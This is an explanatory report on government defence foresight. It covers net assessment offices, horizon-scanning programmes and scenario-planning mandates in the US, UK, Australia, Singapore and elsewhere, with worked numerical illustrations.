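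But most of this happened before Marshall had an office, so it is evidence that bombers imposed costs, not that anybody had planned it. The totals also fit the theory less well than the designs do. American long-range and medium bombers fell from more than 1,700 in 1960 to about 400 in 1980, while Soviet air defences grew. One explanation is that each remaining bomber became harder to stop, because by the 1970s a B-52 could carry up to 20 short-range missiles to attack the defences in its path. Another is that the Soviet air defence service kept growing out of habit, as Marshall had described Soviet organisations doing when he was at RAND. If so, a few more bombers might have added very little to what Moscow would have spent anyway. Soviet planners also had to worry about NATO's shorter-range aircraft, China and American spy planes.

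The argument also had a mixed effect on decisions. In 1976 Marshall and James Roche, a member of his staff, wrote a paper on competing with the Soviet Union that recommended looking for this kind of advantage. The following year President Carter cancelled the B-1, the bomber that would have kept up the pressure on the Soviet Union, and chose cruise missiles carried by older aircraft. President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981 and ordered 100, at a promised price of $20.5 billion in 1981 dollars. The cost-imposing argument justifies that purchase only if Moscow spent a good deal extra in response. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, an extra $10 billion would have burdened it about as much as $20.5 billion burdened the United States. The published case for the argument relies on totals like those in the table, which record what the Soviet Union had but not what it would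 have bought if Carter's cancellation had stood.

On the four-part test, the bomber argument named the technology and the effect but gave no date, and its link to a decision is uncertain. It is still more useful than the weapons count, which would have led an American planner to worry about the wrong row of the table.

### British, Australian and Soviet versions

Britain adapted the American idea. The Ministry of Defence announced the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in 2020 and set it up in 2022, with about 30 staff. They compare Britain with its rivals, and the "challenge" in the name means they also argue against the ministry's own plans and assumptions, for example by playing the enemy in war games. The office's first director, Rob Johnson, was a historian of war from Oxford. In 2024, after he had left, he told the Financial Times that Britain was not ready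 to fight a conflict of any scale. The office is too new, and its work too secret, for outsiders to judge whether it has changed what the ministry buys.

For decades Australian planners assumed that they would have ten years' warning of a major attack, and they built a "balanced" force able to do a little of everything. A 2020 policy update dropped the assumption. In 2023 the Defence Strategic Review, led by the former defence chief Angus Houston and the former defence minister Stephen Smith, recommended using net assessment to plan a force focused on the most serious military risks. Australia cannot match China ship for ship, so planners ask whether Australian forces could make it too dangerous for an attacker to operate in the country's northern approaches.

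This breaks Marshall's rule. Australian net assessment feeds directly into a published strategy and a list of equipment to buy, so the people who write it are much closer to the programmes than his staff were. A recommendation that goes straight into the budget easily passes the fourth part of the test. But officials who know which ships the government wants may honestly conclude that the balance of forces calls for those ships.

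The Soviet equivalent of net assessment was called "correlation of forces", a term that covered two different practices. Party theorists used it for the worldwide balance between socialism and capitalism, including economics, political movements and morale. In the 1970s they regularly told the party leadership, and the public through the newspapers, that this balance was moving in Moscow's favour. Nobody in the system had much incentive to report that the trend had reversed.

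Military staffs used a far more exact version. Officers gave each type of weapon a coefficient for its quality, multiplied it by the number available, and compared the totals on each sector of the front. Suppose, with made-up coefficients, that an attacker has 300 modern tanks rated at 1.0 and 100 older ones rated at 0.6, and the defender has 150 tanks rated at 1.2. The attacker's total is 360 and the defender's is 180, a ratio of two to one. If the staff thought a breakthrough needed five to one, they would move forces from quieter sectors until they reached that ratio. Unlike Marshall's method, this calculation was quick and every headquarters could repeat it. Its weakness was that a new technology appeared only as a slightly higher coefficient, even if it changed how armies should fight.

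Marshall's office paid close attention to these Soviet calculations because deterrence depends on what the other side believes about the military balance. An American estimate of who would win in Europe therefore mattered less than the one the Soviet General Staff would reach by its own methods. The office's 1992 assessment of the military-technical revolution later drew on Soviet officers' writing about new weapons.

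| | Main readers | What they receive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Office of Net Assessment, 1973–2025** | The defence secretary and deputy | Classified diagnoses, without recommended programmes | High, while the secretary protected it |
| **UK Office for Net Assessment and Challenge** | The defence secretary and senior officials | Classified assessments, and criticism of the ministry's plans | Moderate, because it sits inside the ministry it challenges |
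| **Australian net assessment** | Ministers and force planners | Analysis that supports the published strategy and equipment plan | Lower, because it is part of the planning process |
| **Soviet correlation of forces** | Party leaders; military commanders | Political judgements; numerical ratios for each front | Very low for the political version, which had to agree with doctrine |

### The case against the American office

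Critics have long complained about the office's secrecy. Its main products are classified, so outsiders mostly judge it by the studies it commissioned and the memories of people who worked there and liked Marshall. Defenders reply that an assessment of American weaknesses would be most useful to the rival it covers. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why so few assessments from the early decades are public now that the Soviet Union is gone.

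The method's looseness is a more serious problem. Marshall never issued a manual, and two teams given the same question could produce quite different assessments. The nearest thing to a handbook is a 2006 article in an Army journal by Paul Bracken, a Yale professor. Defenders say that a fixed procedure would have turned the work into routine scoring, like the Soviet ratios, and that the hard part is choosing the right question. They are probably right about the risk, but without a procedure, a good assessment depends on a good assessor, whose skill a successor cannot easily inherit.

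Critics also accuse the office of inflating threats. In 2003 it paid outside consultants to describe the consequences of a sudden change in the climate. The consultants presented their work as an extreme scenario, but some newspapers reported it as a secret Pentagon prediction of catastrophe. Other critics thought the office exaggerated China's military rise in the 1990s. Its defenders now cite China as a success, and they have a good case on the general direction of China's military power. Marshall's record on the Soviet Union doesn't fit the accusation neatly either, because he thought Moscow was straining to pay for its forces, which made the country look weaker over the long run.

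The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to a New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member who defended the office for CNAS, said it had a research budget of about $20 million and a staff of about a dozen. Most of the research money therefore went to outside researchers, many of them at Washington think tanks that later praised the office. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had kept too little paperwork on four contracts, worth about $1 million, with an academic who had also been an FBI source.

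Senator Chuck Grassley scrutinised the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for years. In February 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth which net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and what contracts it had signed in the past decade. He wrote that he feared the office was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer". His question about output is reasonable, and it cannot be answered from public sources. The budget is a weaker complaint, because at $20 million a year the office would have taken a thousand years to spend the planned cost of Reagan's B-1 programme, even before adjusting for inflation. If one assessment in a decade stopped a bad purchase of that size, it saved far more than the office spent.

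### Closure and partial return

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the office's influence rose and fell with the defence secretary's priorities and relationship with the director. The secretary was its only reader, so it had no other customers to defend it if the secretary lost interest. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Ashton Carter, who appointed Baker in 2015, reportedly wanted more work on near-term threats alongside the long studies.

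Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment" on 13 March 2025. Breaking Defense reported that he told officials to move the civilian staff to other "mission critical positions", return the military staff to their services and end all the office's contracts. He also gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. A spokesman quoted in Bertuca (2025), *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, said the aim was a rebuilt office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". The Pentagon said that the decision would put resources into the most pressing security challenges, and that it still wanted rigorous long-term assessments. In these statements, neither Hegseth nor the Pentagon identified an assessment that had been wrong or explained what the new office would do differently.

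*Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), an opinion piece in The Hill, called the order "vendetta-driven". *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argued that closure would push the Pentagon towards short-term concerns, weaken its understanding of Chinese strategy and so help China. The first point is convincing, since an office told to follow current priorities is badly placed to question them. The claim that closure would help China is much harder to accept. China gains from the loss of a dozen analysts only if their work was changing American decisions, and the office's secrecy prevents either side from proving that it was.

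The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, and it now has a smaller budget. A Department of Defense list updated in August 2026 still puts the director of net assessment among former positions and names no successor. This is consistent with the Post's report, because the office could return without its director regaining the former rank of "principal staff assistant", which brings direct access to the secretary.

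The budget supports the same reading. A line called "ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis" pays for some of the office's research, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *ODNA Technology & Research Analysis* (2017) links an earlier version of the line to the Office of Net Assessment. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), which the Pentagon published under its new secondary name, the Department of War, shows that the line received $2.9 million in fiscal 2025 and $3.5 million in 2026, with $3.3 million requested for 2027. The line never covered the whole research budget, so these figures show that some funding survived but not how much the office lost. The Pentagon released its 2026 request in June 2025, more than three months after the closure order. HigherGov's summary of that request, *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, lists work planned under this line for fiscal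 2025 and 2026, including assessments of possible revolutionary advances in the biosciences that could affect future warfare.

As of late 2026, the United States appears to have a smaller net assessment office, with no publicly listed director and no formal direct line to the secretary. Marshall's staff could tell a secretary that a favourite programme was helping the other side because they reported to the secretary directly. The new office's staff may still reach such conclusions, but someone else will probably decide whether the secretary reads them.

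## How do horizon-scanning bodies pick important signs out of the noise?

Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a possible important change, and refer the most promising ones to officials who can act. Technology intelligence units and net assessment offices start from a rival they already worry about, but horizon scanners look almost everywhere. They therefore collect far more than anybody can read, and much of their work is deciding what to discard.

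How far ahead horizon-scanning bodies look depends on the country. The official British definition, in the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025), covers threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Singapore's scanners typically looked only two to five years ahead.

### From a journal to an official's desk

To illustrate the steps, suppose a university laboratory reports a battery that holds three times as much energy per kilogram as those on sale.

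Scanners first have to find the signs. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, describes its methods in techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025). Its staff do desk research, gather tips from other departments, talk to experts, and analyse publications, patents and private investment. Most of these sources lag behind new developments. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it, and investment figures reflect what investors already believe.

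Scanners then remove duplicates. The battery may turn up in a paper, a press release and 40 news stories, and counting all 42 would make one laboratory's work look like a trend. Two departments may also follow the same technology under different names. To reduce that confusion, the Government Office for Science introduced a list of more than 350 technologies, each with a definition, in *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025).

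Teams then score each item. The example form in the Government Office for Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024) has boxes for the scale of the impact and the certainty of the outcome, each from 1 to 5, and for the likely date. The ranking depends on how a team combines the scores. If it multiplies impact by certainty, a battery that scores 5 and 1 gets 5, while a slightly better field radio that scores 2 and 4 gets 8 and ranks higher. Multiplying therefore pushes weak signals down the list because they are uncertain. It is safer to rank items by impact and novelty, and to treat low certainty as a reason to look for more evidence. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence framework* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) proposes a more formal way to weigh the evidence behind each item before ranking it for policymakers.

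Workshop participants can correct the scores if they know different things. A chemist might point out that the new battery cells fail after 20 charges, which rules them out for cars. An officer might reply that they could still power a loitering munition, which needs only one charge.

An official whose budget or policy the battery could affect then needs to take ownership of the issue. British scanning often failed at this step. Jon Day, who reviewed horizon scanning for the government in 2012, told MPs that scanners had mostly chosen their own topics, with no particular reader in mind. Once finished, a paper was "essentially thrown over the wall into the policy area", according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013).

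Finally, horizon-scanning bodies should check their earlier forecasts. In 2015 a British team reviewed its government's earlier technology lists to see which technologies had progressed as predicted, which had stalled and which were new, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government reviews the potential benefits offered by emerging technologies* (2015). Cloud computing had become familiar, but fusion power had not arrived.

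### Why most forwarded items don't matter

Suppose 1,000 items come in and 10 of them point to something important. A good filter might catch 80 per cent of the important items and wrongly pass only 10 per cent of the other 990. It would then forward 8 important items and 99 unimportant ones, so about 7 per cent of the items officials receive would matter.

The poor result comes from the base rate, the share of important items in the original pile. With 99 unimportant items for every important one, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

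If officials take half an hour to consider each of the 107 items, they need more than 53 hours, and they spend nearly 50 of those hours on items that don't matter. An official who reads 10 items picked at random has a 44 per cent chance of finding nothing important. That official could quite reasonably stop reading, and the filter's 80 per cent success rate would then be of no use.

The table compares the original filter with a stricter one, which is the obvious remedy, and with a second check by a workshop as accurate as the first filter.

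| | Items forwarded | Important items among them | Share that matter | Important items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original filter** (catches 80%, wrongly passes 10%) | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |
| **Stricter filter** (catches 50%, wrongly passes 2%) | 25 | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| **Original filter, then a workshop** | about 16 | about 6 | 39% | about 4 |

A stricter filter loses real signals because important and unimportant items look much alike early on. A battery design that will prove important may have only one paper behind it, as do hundreds that will never leave the laboratory. A rule that demands more evidence removes them all. Scanners can wait for better evidence, but then they lose the early warning that justified the search.

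In theory the workshop does better, but only if its members make different mistakes from the scanners. People with the same training tend to dismiss the same unfamiliar ideas and accept the same fashionable ones.

The percentages in this example are invented. Real ones are hard to get, because a scanning office can measure its misses only by following up the items it rejected. The original filter rejects 893 items, 2 of which matter. An office that rechecked 100 of those rejects five years later would have about a 79 per cent chance of finding neither, and might wrongly conclude that its filter had missed nothing.

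### Five programmes

| | What prompted it | Where it sits | Who does the work | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | Financial crisis, terrorism and SARS, 1997–2003 | National security secretariat, Prime Minister's Office | Three centres under one director, from 2012 | Software, training and short publications |
| **United Kingdom** | Scanning that policy officials ignored | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | About two full-time staff in the Cabinet Office in 2014, plus departmental teams | Papers of five or six pages for senior officials |
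| **Japan** | The end of growth by catching up with foreign technology | A research institute under the science ministry | Institute staff, who survey thousands of experts | A national survey about every five years |
| **Germany** | Long-term equipment planning | A research institute outside Bonn, and the armed forces' planning office | Contracted scientists and a small military section | Technology forecasts and topic studies |
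| **NATO** | A regular update for allied leaders | Office of the Chief Scientist, Brussels | Nine named contributors and a network of experts | A public report and a classified volume |

### Singapore

Peter Ho, the official who started Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, recounts its history in Tan and Hoo's *Thinking about the Future* (2008). Singapore already used scenario planning, but it had not helped the government anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003. A 2004 security review identified scanning as a capability the government needed, and work on the system began in earnest in 2005.

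John Poindexter, a retired American admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, influenced Ho. When they met in July 2002, Poindexter was running Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to find terrorists by searching many linked databases. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after protests about privacy. Ho regretted this and called the Singapore system "a very modest version" of the programme. Poindexter continued to advise the Singaporeans, especially on testing and on persuading agencies to share information.

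The comparison with Poindexter's programme can mislead. The Singaporean designers wrote that their system did no data mining and raised no automatic alarms, because earlier automated warning systems had produced too many false alarms. Analysts used the software to collect mostly open material, tag it, draw models of a problem and share them on a classified network.

Ho wanted the programme to go beyond what he saw as the linear thinking of scenario planning. The first version only partly succeeded. Humera Khan, who assessed the software in the same book, found that its models could map what influenced what but not simulate how a situation would change over time.

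Lock Pin Chew, the programme's director, told Brockmann (*Integrating Foresight into Policy*, 2013) that he had split the old scanning centre in two in a January 2012 reorganisation. A Think Centre would write for policymakers and a Solutions Centre would train them and work on their problems, while the existing Experimentation Centre kept building tools. Chew said the hardest part was getting support from officials too busy with the present. Projects their bosses cared about got staff and money, but he saw that this favoured ideas the bosses already believed.

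Chew named projects with the housing and education ministries, and sceptics whom workshops had won over, but no decision that the work had changed. Such evidence is also missing for the Centre for Strategic Futures, a separate team of ten in the Prime Minister's Office. Ho, who founded it, told GovInsider's *Revealed* that its staff never take credit for a policy. This probably makes ministries more willing to listen, but it leaves outsiders no way to check whether the team has influenced policy.

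### The United Kingdom and the Day review

The Cabinet Office scrapped its security-oriented horizon-scanning team in 2010 (Ross, 2013, *Civil servants have built a telescope*). Two years later the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Jeremy Heywood, asked Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, to find out what scanning was still going on. The committee tests intelligence reports for ministers, and Day had used scanning work at the Ministry of Defence.

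Day found capable teams that hardly knew of one another, not the shortage of trained people he had expected. The Ministry of Defence published a long study called *Global Strategic Trends*, but most of the rest of government did not know it existed. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) also quotes his complaint, in the review published in January 2013, that ministers and officials were "too focussed on tactical issues".

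The government accepted all of Day's recommendations. Heywood chaired a quarterly group of top officials, and Day chaired a monthly one beneath it. "Communities of interest" drawn from existing departmental teams researched five subjects, including emerging technologies. Day had considered a single central organisation but feared it would lead to bureaucracy and groupthink. He also warned MPs that, by one academic's count, governments had tried to revive this work nine or ten times since the 1950s and failed every time.

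In May 2014 the MPs called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). They objected that only civil servants sat on the new bodies. That was true of the steering groups, though Day had said outsiders would join the communities of interest. SOIF's *Will the UK Government’s new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, from a group of foresight practitioners, raised the deeper problem that departments were writing the papers, which made the papers unlikely to challenge departmental policy.

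Heywood told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that if the work changed nothing within a couple of years, "we will quietly pack up and move on" (*Oral evidence*, 2014). The programme was still running in 2016, but the best evidence of scanning changing decisions comes from before Day's reforms. In written evidence for the same inquiry, HM Government credited a 2006 study of infectious diseases with driving a £55 million investment in new diagnostic tools, and a 2004 study with shaping its flood strategy. These claims are specific, but the government was judging its own work and admitted that it had no firm way to test whether scanning was effective.

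David Willetts, science minister from 2010 to 2014, confirms in *Identifying the technologies that will be key to the UK’s future* that scanning exercises fed into his 2012 choice of "Eight Great Technologies" for public support. Looking back ten years later, he thought the list had held up well, though it left out quantum technology and he had expected self-driving cars too soon. He now describes the first item as "AI and big data", but in 2013 the heading was big data and energy-efficient computing. A broad label makes it easy to credit a forecaster with something they did not foresee, and the Government Office for Science itself counts the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a technology surprise.

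### Japan, Germany and the Delphi method

Japan has surveyed experts about the future more systematically than any other country. Its government ran the first national survey in 1970–71, when Japanese industry had nearly caught up with foreign technology. In the eleventh, in 2019, more than 5,000 experts answered questions about 702 possible developments, including when each would become technically feasible and how much it would matter.

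Most of these surveys have used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often including the reasons behind the most extreme ones, and each expert can revise their own. This process runs for two or more rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous professor or a senior officer from dominating, as they might in a workshop.

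In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires the range had narrowed to roughly 170 to 360.

Agreement among experts does not show that they are right. Suppose five people date a new weapon to 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2055. The last may know of an obstacle that the others have missed, or may be wrong, and the Delphi method helps if the group reads the reasons for each date and reconsiders. But people also move towards the middle to avoid standing out. Delphi then tends to miss disruptive technologies, as any averaging of expert opinion does.

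The Japanese surveys are more clearly linked to decisions than most horizon scanning. The government used the eighth survey, completed in 2005, to help choose research priorities for its 2006–2010 science plan. But the surveys mainly serve civilian science policy, and Japan's defence procurement agency publishes its own outlook on technologies that could matter to the armed forces over the next 20 years or so.

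Germany's research ministry borrowed the Japanese questions for a national Delphi survey in 1993. Its defence ministry relies instead on scientists at a Fraunhofer institute in Euskirchen, near Bonn, who follow a broad range of technologies and write a regular defence technology forecast. The armed forces' planning office also has a Future Analysis section. In 2021 the planning office and a British Ministry of Defence think tank published a joint study of human augmentation, the use of technology to improve soldiers' bodies and minds. The study discussed the military effects of a specific technology in detail, but there is no well-documented public case of it, or of the Fraunhofer forecasts, changing what Germany bought.

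### NATO's trend reports

NATO's science organisation updates its 20-year outlook every few years. Reding and Eaton's *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* was an earlier edition. The latest public edition, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, came out in April 2025 and describes six broad trends, such as a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology.

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, criticises the NATO report for hiding its method, extending current trends in straight lines and neglecting sharp breaks. The article's notes wrongly date the report to 2023, but its complaint about method is easy to confirm. NATO explains its method in less than half a page. Its staff reviewed the organisation's research programme and its "Technology Watch Cards", short notes on emerging technologies. They surveyed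 NATO's network of experts several times, analysed national strategies and think-tank reports with some help from AI tools, and held two workshops in 2024. They also charted the experts' answers on when each trend would mature and how strongly it would affect NATO, on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not publish how many experts answered, how they chose them or what questions they asked.

The same short note also supports the criticism that the reports favour familiar technologies. A research programme contains what members already fund, and national strategies list what ministers already consider important, so a technology missing from both has few ways into the report. Changes to NATO's list of emerging and disruptive technologies follow a similar pattern. According to *Science and technology trends*, published by the British conference centre Wilton Park, NATO removed data because it considered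 the field mature, and added new materials, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications. All three were large, well-funded fields long before NATO listed them.

In NATO's defence, the report is for leaders of 32 countries who need a common vocabulary, which a list of obscure possibilities would not provide. The critical article recommends the Delphi method as one remedy. This would make the process easier to inspect, but the same network would probably favour the same technologies in a Delphi survey.

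The report also does poorly on the four-part test. It forecasts that synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, will have a revolutionary effect on civilian and military life within 20 years. This names a technology and gives a very loose date, but it does not identify a way of fighting that would stop working. The public volume's advice to leaders is similarly general, such as carefully monitoring the long-term effects of technology. NATO put its equipment recommendations in a second, classified volume, so outsiders cannot trace any purchase back to them.

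## What do scenario-planning mandates require officials to do?

Scenario-planning mandates require officials to describe several possible futures and, in the stricter cases, to check their plans against each one. Officials can leave a horizon scanner's list unread, but a planner who must show how one force would fare in four different wars has to consider the future, at least formally. How much thought officials give it depends on who issued the mandate and what happens to those who ignore it.

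### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario planning owes much to work RAND did for the American military after the Second World War, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review* (2009) is an unusually well-documented official example. The agencies ran it in 2008 to ask what the world of 2025 might require of them.

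Planners first list the driving forces, the broad trends that will shape the answer. The American team's list included population and health, technology, and conditions inside the United States. Planners then separate the forces they can treat as fixed from those they can't. Population is the usual example of a fixed force, because everybody who will be 20 in 2040 is already alive. Planners then pick the one or two remaining forces that matter most to the decision and call them critical uncertainties.

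Before developing its own scenarios, the American team wrote down the future the government already assumed, which allowed people to disagree with it. The team drew this "official future" from about 20 official documents and dozens of journal articles. In it, the United States stayed pre-eminent even though its relative power declined, and its interests and values did not change. The documents contradicted one another in places, but managers relied on this picture whenever they hired people or chose a computer system.

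The team built four futures from two critical uncertainties: whether states or other groups would dominate world affairs, and whether the main players would align or fragment. If states dominated, the West might face a bloc centred on China, Russia, India and Iran, or every large state might scramble for resources on its own. If states weakened, power might pass to corporations and megacities, or to groups based on shared identity.

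Most planners write between two and five futures. A single future is just a forecast, and few people can keep more than five in mind. Readers who get three tend to settle on the middle one.

Four working groups then each took one future and listed what the agencies would have to do in it. They compared the lists at a workshop in November 2008. They called capabilities that were useful across the futures "safe bets", and those that mattered only in an unlikely but very damaging future "strategic bets". In 2001 and 2005 the agencies had tested themselves only against a few demanding situations, which can show where an organisation would fail but not which purchases would be useful in very different worlds.

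### One fuel depot in four futures

Suppose an army has £200 million to protect a large fuel depot from drones until 2040, and its draft plan spends everything on radio jammers. The planners take it as given that drone prices will keep falling. Their critical uncertainties are whether attacking drones will still need a radio link to a pilot, and whether an attacker will send 100 or 3,000 at once.

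Officials compare the draft, which spends all the money on jammers, with a mixed plan that spends half on jammers and half on guns. In a made-up example, the full set of jammers stops 95 per cent of radio-steered drones. The smaller set stops 80 per cent, and the guns can shoot down up to 300 more drones in one attack. Neither set of jammers stops drones that steer themselves.

| Future | Drones that get through: jammers only | Drones that get through: jammers and guns |
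|---|---|---|
| **100 radio-steered drones** | 5 | 0 |
| **3,000 radio-steered drones** | 150 | 300 |
| **100 self-steering drones** | 100 | 0 |
| **3,000 self-steering drones** | 3,000 | 2,700 |

The draft plan does better only if the attacker sends thousands of drones that still need a pilot. The mixed plan does better in the other three futures, but both plans fail so badly against 3,000 self-steering drones that the choice between them hardly matters. That result is the most useful in the table because it leads the planners to ask whether so much fuel should be kept in one place.

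The army therefore changes its decision and buys the mixed defence. It also asks for money to spread the fuel over a dozen smaller sites, a safe bet because it helps in all four futures. It funds a small project on cheap interceptor drones, a strategic bet that would matter most in the worst future. And it asks its intelligence staff to report the first drone that hits a target after losing its radio link, since that would suggest which half of the table is coming true.

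The answer depends heavily on which scenarios the planners include. If they had described only radio-steered drones, the jammers would have looked like a reasonable purchase. An organisation that controls the scenarios can therefore choose ones that justify the equipment it already wants.

### Laws

Congress first ordered a Quadrennial Defense Review in a 1996 act, and the Pentagon produced the reviews from 1997 to 2014, according to the Department of Defense's short official history, *Quadrennial Defense Review*. The U.S. Code's *Quadrennial defense review* (2011) required the defence secretary to set out a defence programme for the next 20 years, describe the scenarios behind it, and report how technologies expected over that period would affect the size and shape of the forces.

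For the first review under a 1999 version of the law, Congress listed technologies that the Pentagon had to consider, including precision-guided munitions, stealth and night vision. American forces had used all three in the 1991 Gulf War, so the list did little to make officials look 20 years ahead. In 2008 Congress also chose a forecast, telling the Pentagon to plan for climate change using the middle projections of the United Nations' climate panel.

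The Pentagon complied unevenly. GAO found in 2007 that officials had not fully carried out the risk assessments the law required, because they had no tools for measuring risk. It also noted that the Pentagon had announced 92,000 more soldiers and marines a year after publishing its 2006 review. The 2010 review did change the scenarios, putting long stabilisation operations and defence of the homeland on a par with major regional wars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* (2010). By then American troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for more than eight years, so the change did not anticipate events.

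At an April hearing of the House Armed Services Committee (2014), its Republican chairman, Buck McKeon, told the Pentagon to rewrite that year's review, complaining that the reviews had "grown less compliant with the law". One of his objections, according to the defence technology association AFCEA, was that the review gave five years of guidance instead of 20. Christine Wormuth, the official responsible for it, replied that her staff had looked 20 years ahead. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, thought nobody had a good record of predicting where the country would fight. He wanted the Pentagon to choose among threats, because "if you have 20 top priorities, then you have none".

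McKeon and Wormuth could both have been right, because her staff could study a 20-year horizon and still publish a force plan that reflected the next five budgets. The law set no penalty for a weak review, so a dissatisfied Congress could do little more than complain or change the law. Congress first replaced the review with a similar "Defense Strategy Review", then dropped that too in its defence act for fiscal 2017.

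The successor law, in the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense*, requires a national defence strategy every four years. In its 2024 text, which Congress has since amended, the strategy must state the "assumed force planning scenarios" and the major investments planned for the next five years. Major weapons usually take much longer than five years to deliver, so the Pentagon can meet this requirement without discussing the period when its newest programmes will reach troops. The 2024 text no longer includes the duty to assess technologies expected over 20 years. In December 2025, Congress returned to longer horizons for one technology when it ordered the Pentagon to study the future of advanced AI.

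Governments can also ignore a mandate with little consequence. American law requires the president to produce a national security strategy every year, but since 2002 presidents have published one about every three or four years, and Congress has mostly tolerated the delays. Britain has no such law. Its governments hold defence reviews because they have promised to, and they choose the date.

### Orders inside a ministry

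Ministries also order their own staff to use scenarios. The Pentagon's Support for Strategic Analysis process was meant to give the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines the same scenarios and data so that leaders could compare the services' proposals. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that officials struggled to agree on a common starting point, that the services' studies largely supported their existing forces, and that leaders had no way to compare options across services.

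Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* reports that GAO's auditors found the services avoiding what the auditors called "boundary-pushing analyses" for fear that the results would put their own forces at risk. Service officials also said that they seldom explored alternatives unless senior leaders told them to. In the depot example, relying on the services for these analyses would be like asking the jammer unit to write the futures. The defence secretary can order the services to run scenarios, but can't easily make them look for one in which they lose money.

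The US Army has a different problem. Its futures staff and scientists barely work together. *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of a National Academies study, examines three Army programmes.

- **The Futures Study Program** develops and tests the Army's idea of how it will fight in 2040. Most of its work is secret.
- **Focused Excursions** are quarterly events, run by the Army Research Laboratory, at which soldiers and scientists play war games about technologies that might exist in 2040 and later. The results are meant to inform the Futures Study Program.
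- **The Mad Scientist Initiative** explores future warfare in public, through a blog, a podcast and events with universities and companies. The Army set it up in response to the 9/11 Commission's finding that officials had failed to imagine the attacks.

In practice, commanders and the Army's concept writers supply the questions for the Focused Excursions. Scientists have little chance to raise their own, and they generally can't obtain the Futures Study reports. Only Army personnel can take part in either programme, which excludes the companies and universities where much new technology begins. The Mad Scientist Initiative does bring in outsiders, but it has few staff and no way to get its ideas into a laboratory or a war game.

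The committee found "no substantive evidence of integration" between the Army's research and its futures work, and virtually none of the Army's many futures methods produced results precise enough for researchers to use. War games were the best integrated of these methods, but they are costly and mostly cover near-term equipment, because players can't sensibly simulate a weapon whose performance nobody knows.

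The committee relied heavily on presentations by Army officials and outside experts in March 2025, and secret work might contain links that it didn't see. But Army presenters acknowledged the disconnect themselves, which makes the finding hard to dismiss. Army futures work can therefore describe a technology well and still fail the last part of the four-part test, because it doesn't lead to a decision about research.

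The Pentagon had already ordered the Army in April 2025 to merge the two commands that house these programmes, and the committee saw the merger as a chance to connect the programmes. It also recommended a bigger role for the Army's senior research scientists. The Army has more than 40 of them, with a status similar to a general's, so they could get an idea from a scenario into a research budget. The committee's proposal for software to collect and track insights is less promising, because officials who can't read everything that horizon scanners send them won't have more time for a larger database.

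### Six foresight programmes

Most public foresight documents come from practice or internal instruction, and few oblige anybody outside the office that writes them to act.

| | Basis | Looks ahead | Form | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global Trends** (US intelligence agencies, 1997–2021) | Custom | 15–20 years | Trends and scenarios | New presidents' staff, and the public |
| **Joint Operating Environment** (US military) | Internal military tasking | About 20 years | Trends and likely kinds of conflict | Officers who write plans for how the services will fight together |
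| **Global Strategic Trends** (UK Ministry of Defence) | Ministry practice | About 30 years | Trends and, in the 2024 edition, five invented worlds | Defence planners and reviewers |
| **Strategic Foresight Analysis** (NATO) | Internal NATO tasking | About 20 years | Trends and risks | NATO military planners |
| **Red Team** (France, 2019–2023) | Temporary ministry project | To 2030–2060 | Illustrated stories | Armed forces and weapons buyers |
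| **National scenarios** (Singapore) | Government practice | About 20 years | A few contrasting stories | Ministries preparing plans and budgets |

Readers outside a scenario's intended audience can mistake it for a forecast. The 2008 edition of the US military's Joint Operating Environment described the sudden collapse of Pakistan or Mexico as a worst case, but newspapers treated it as something the Pentagon expected, which angered Mexican officials.

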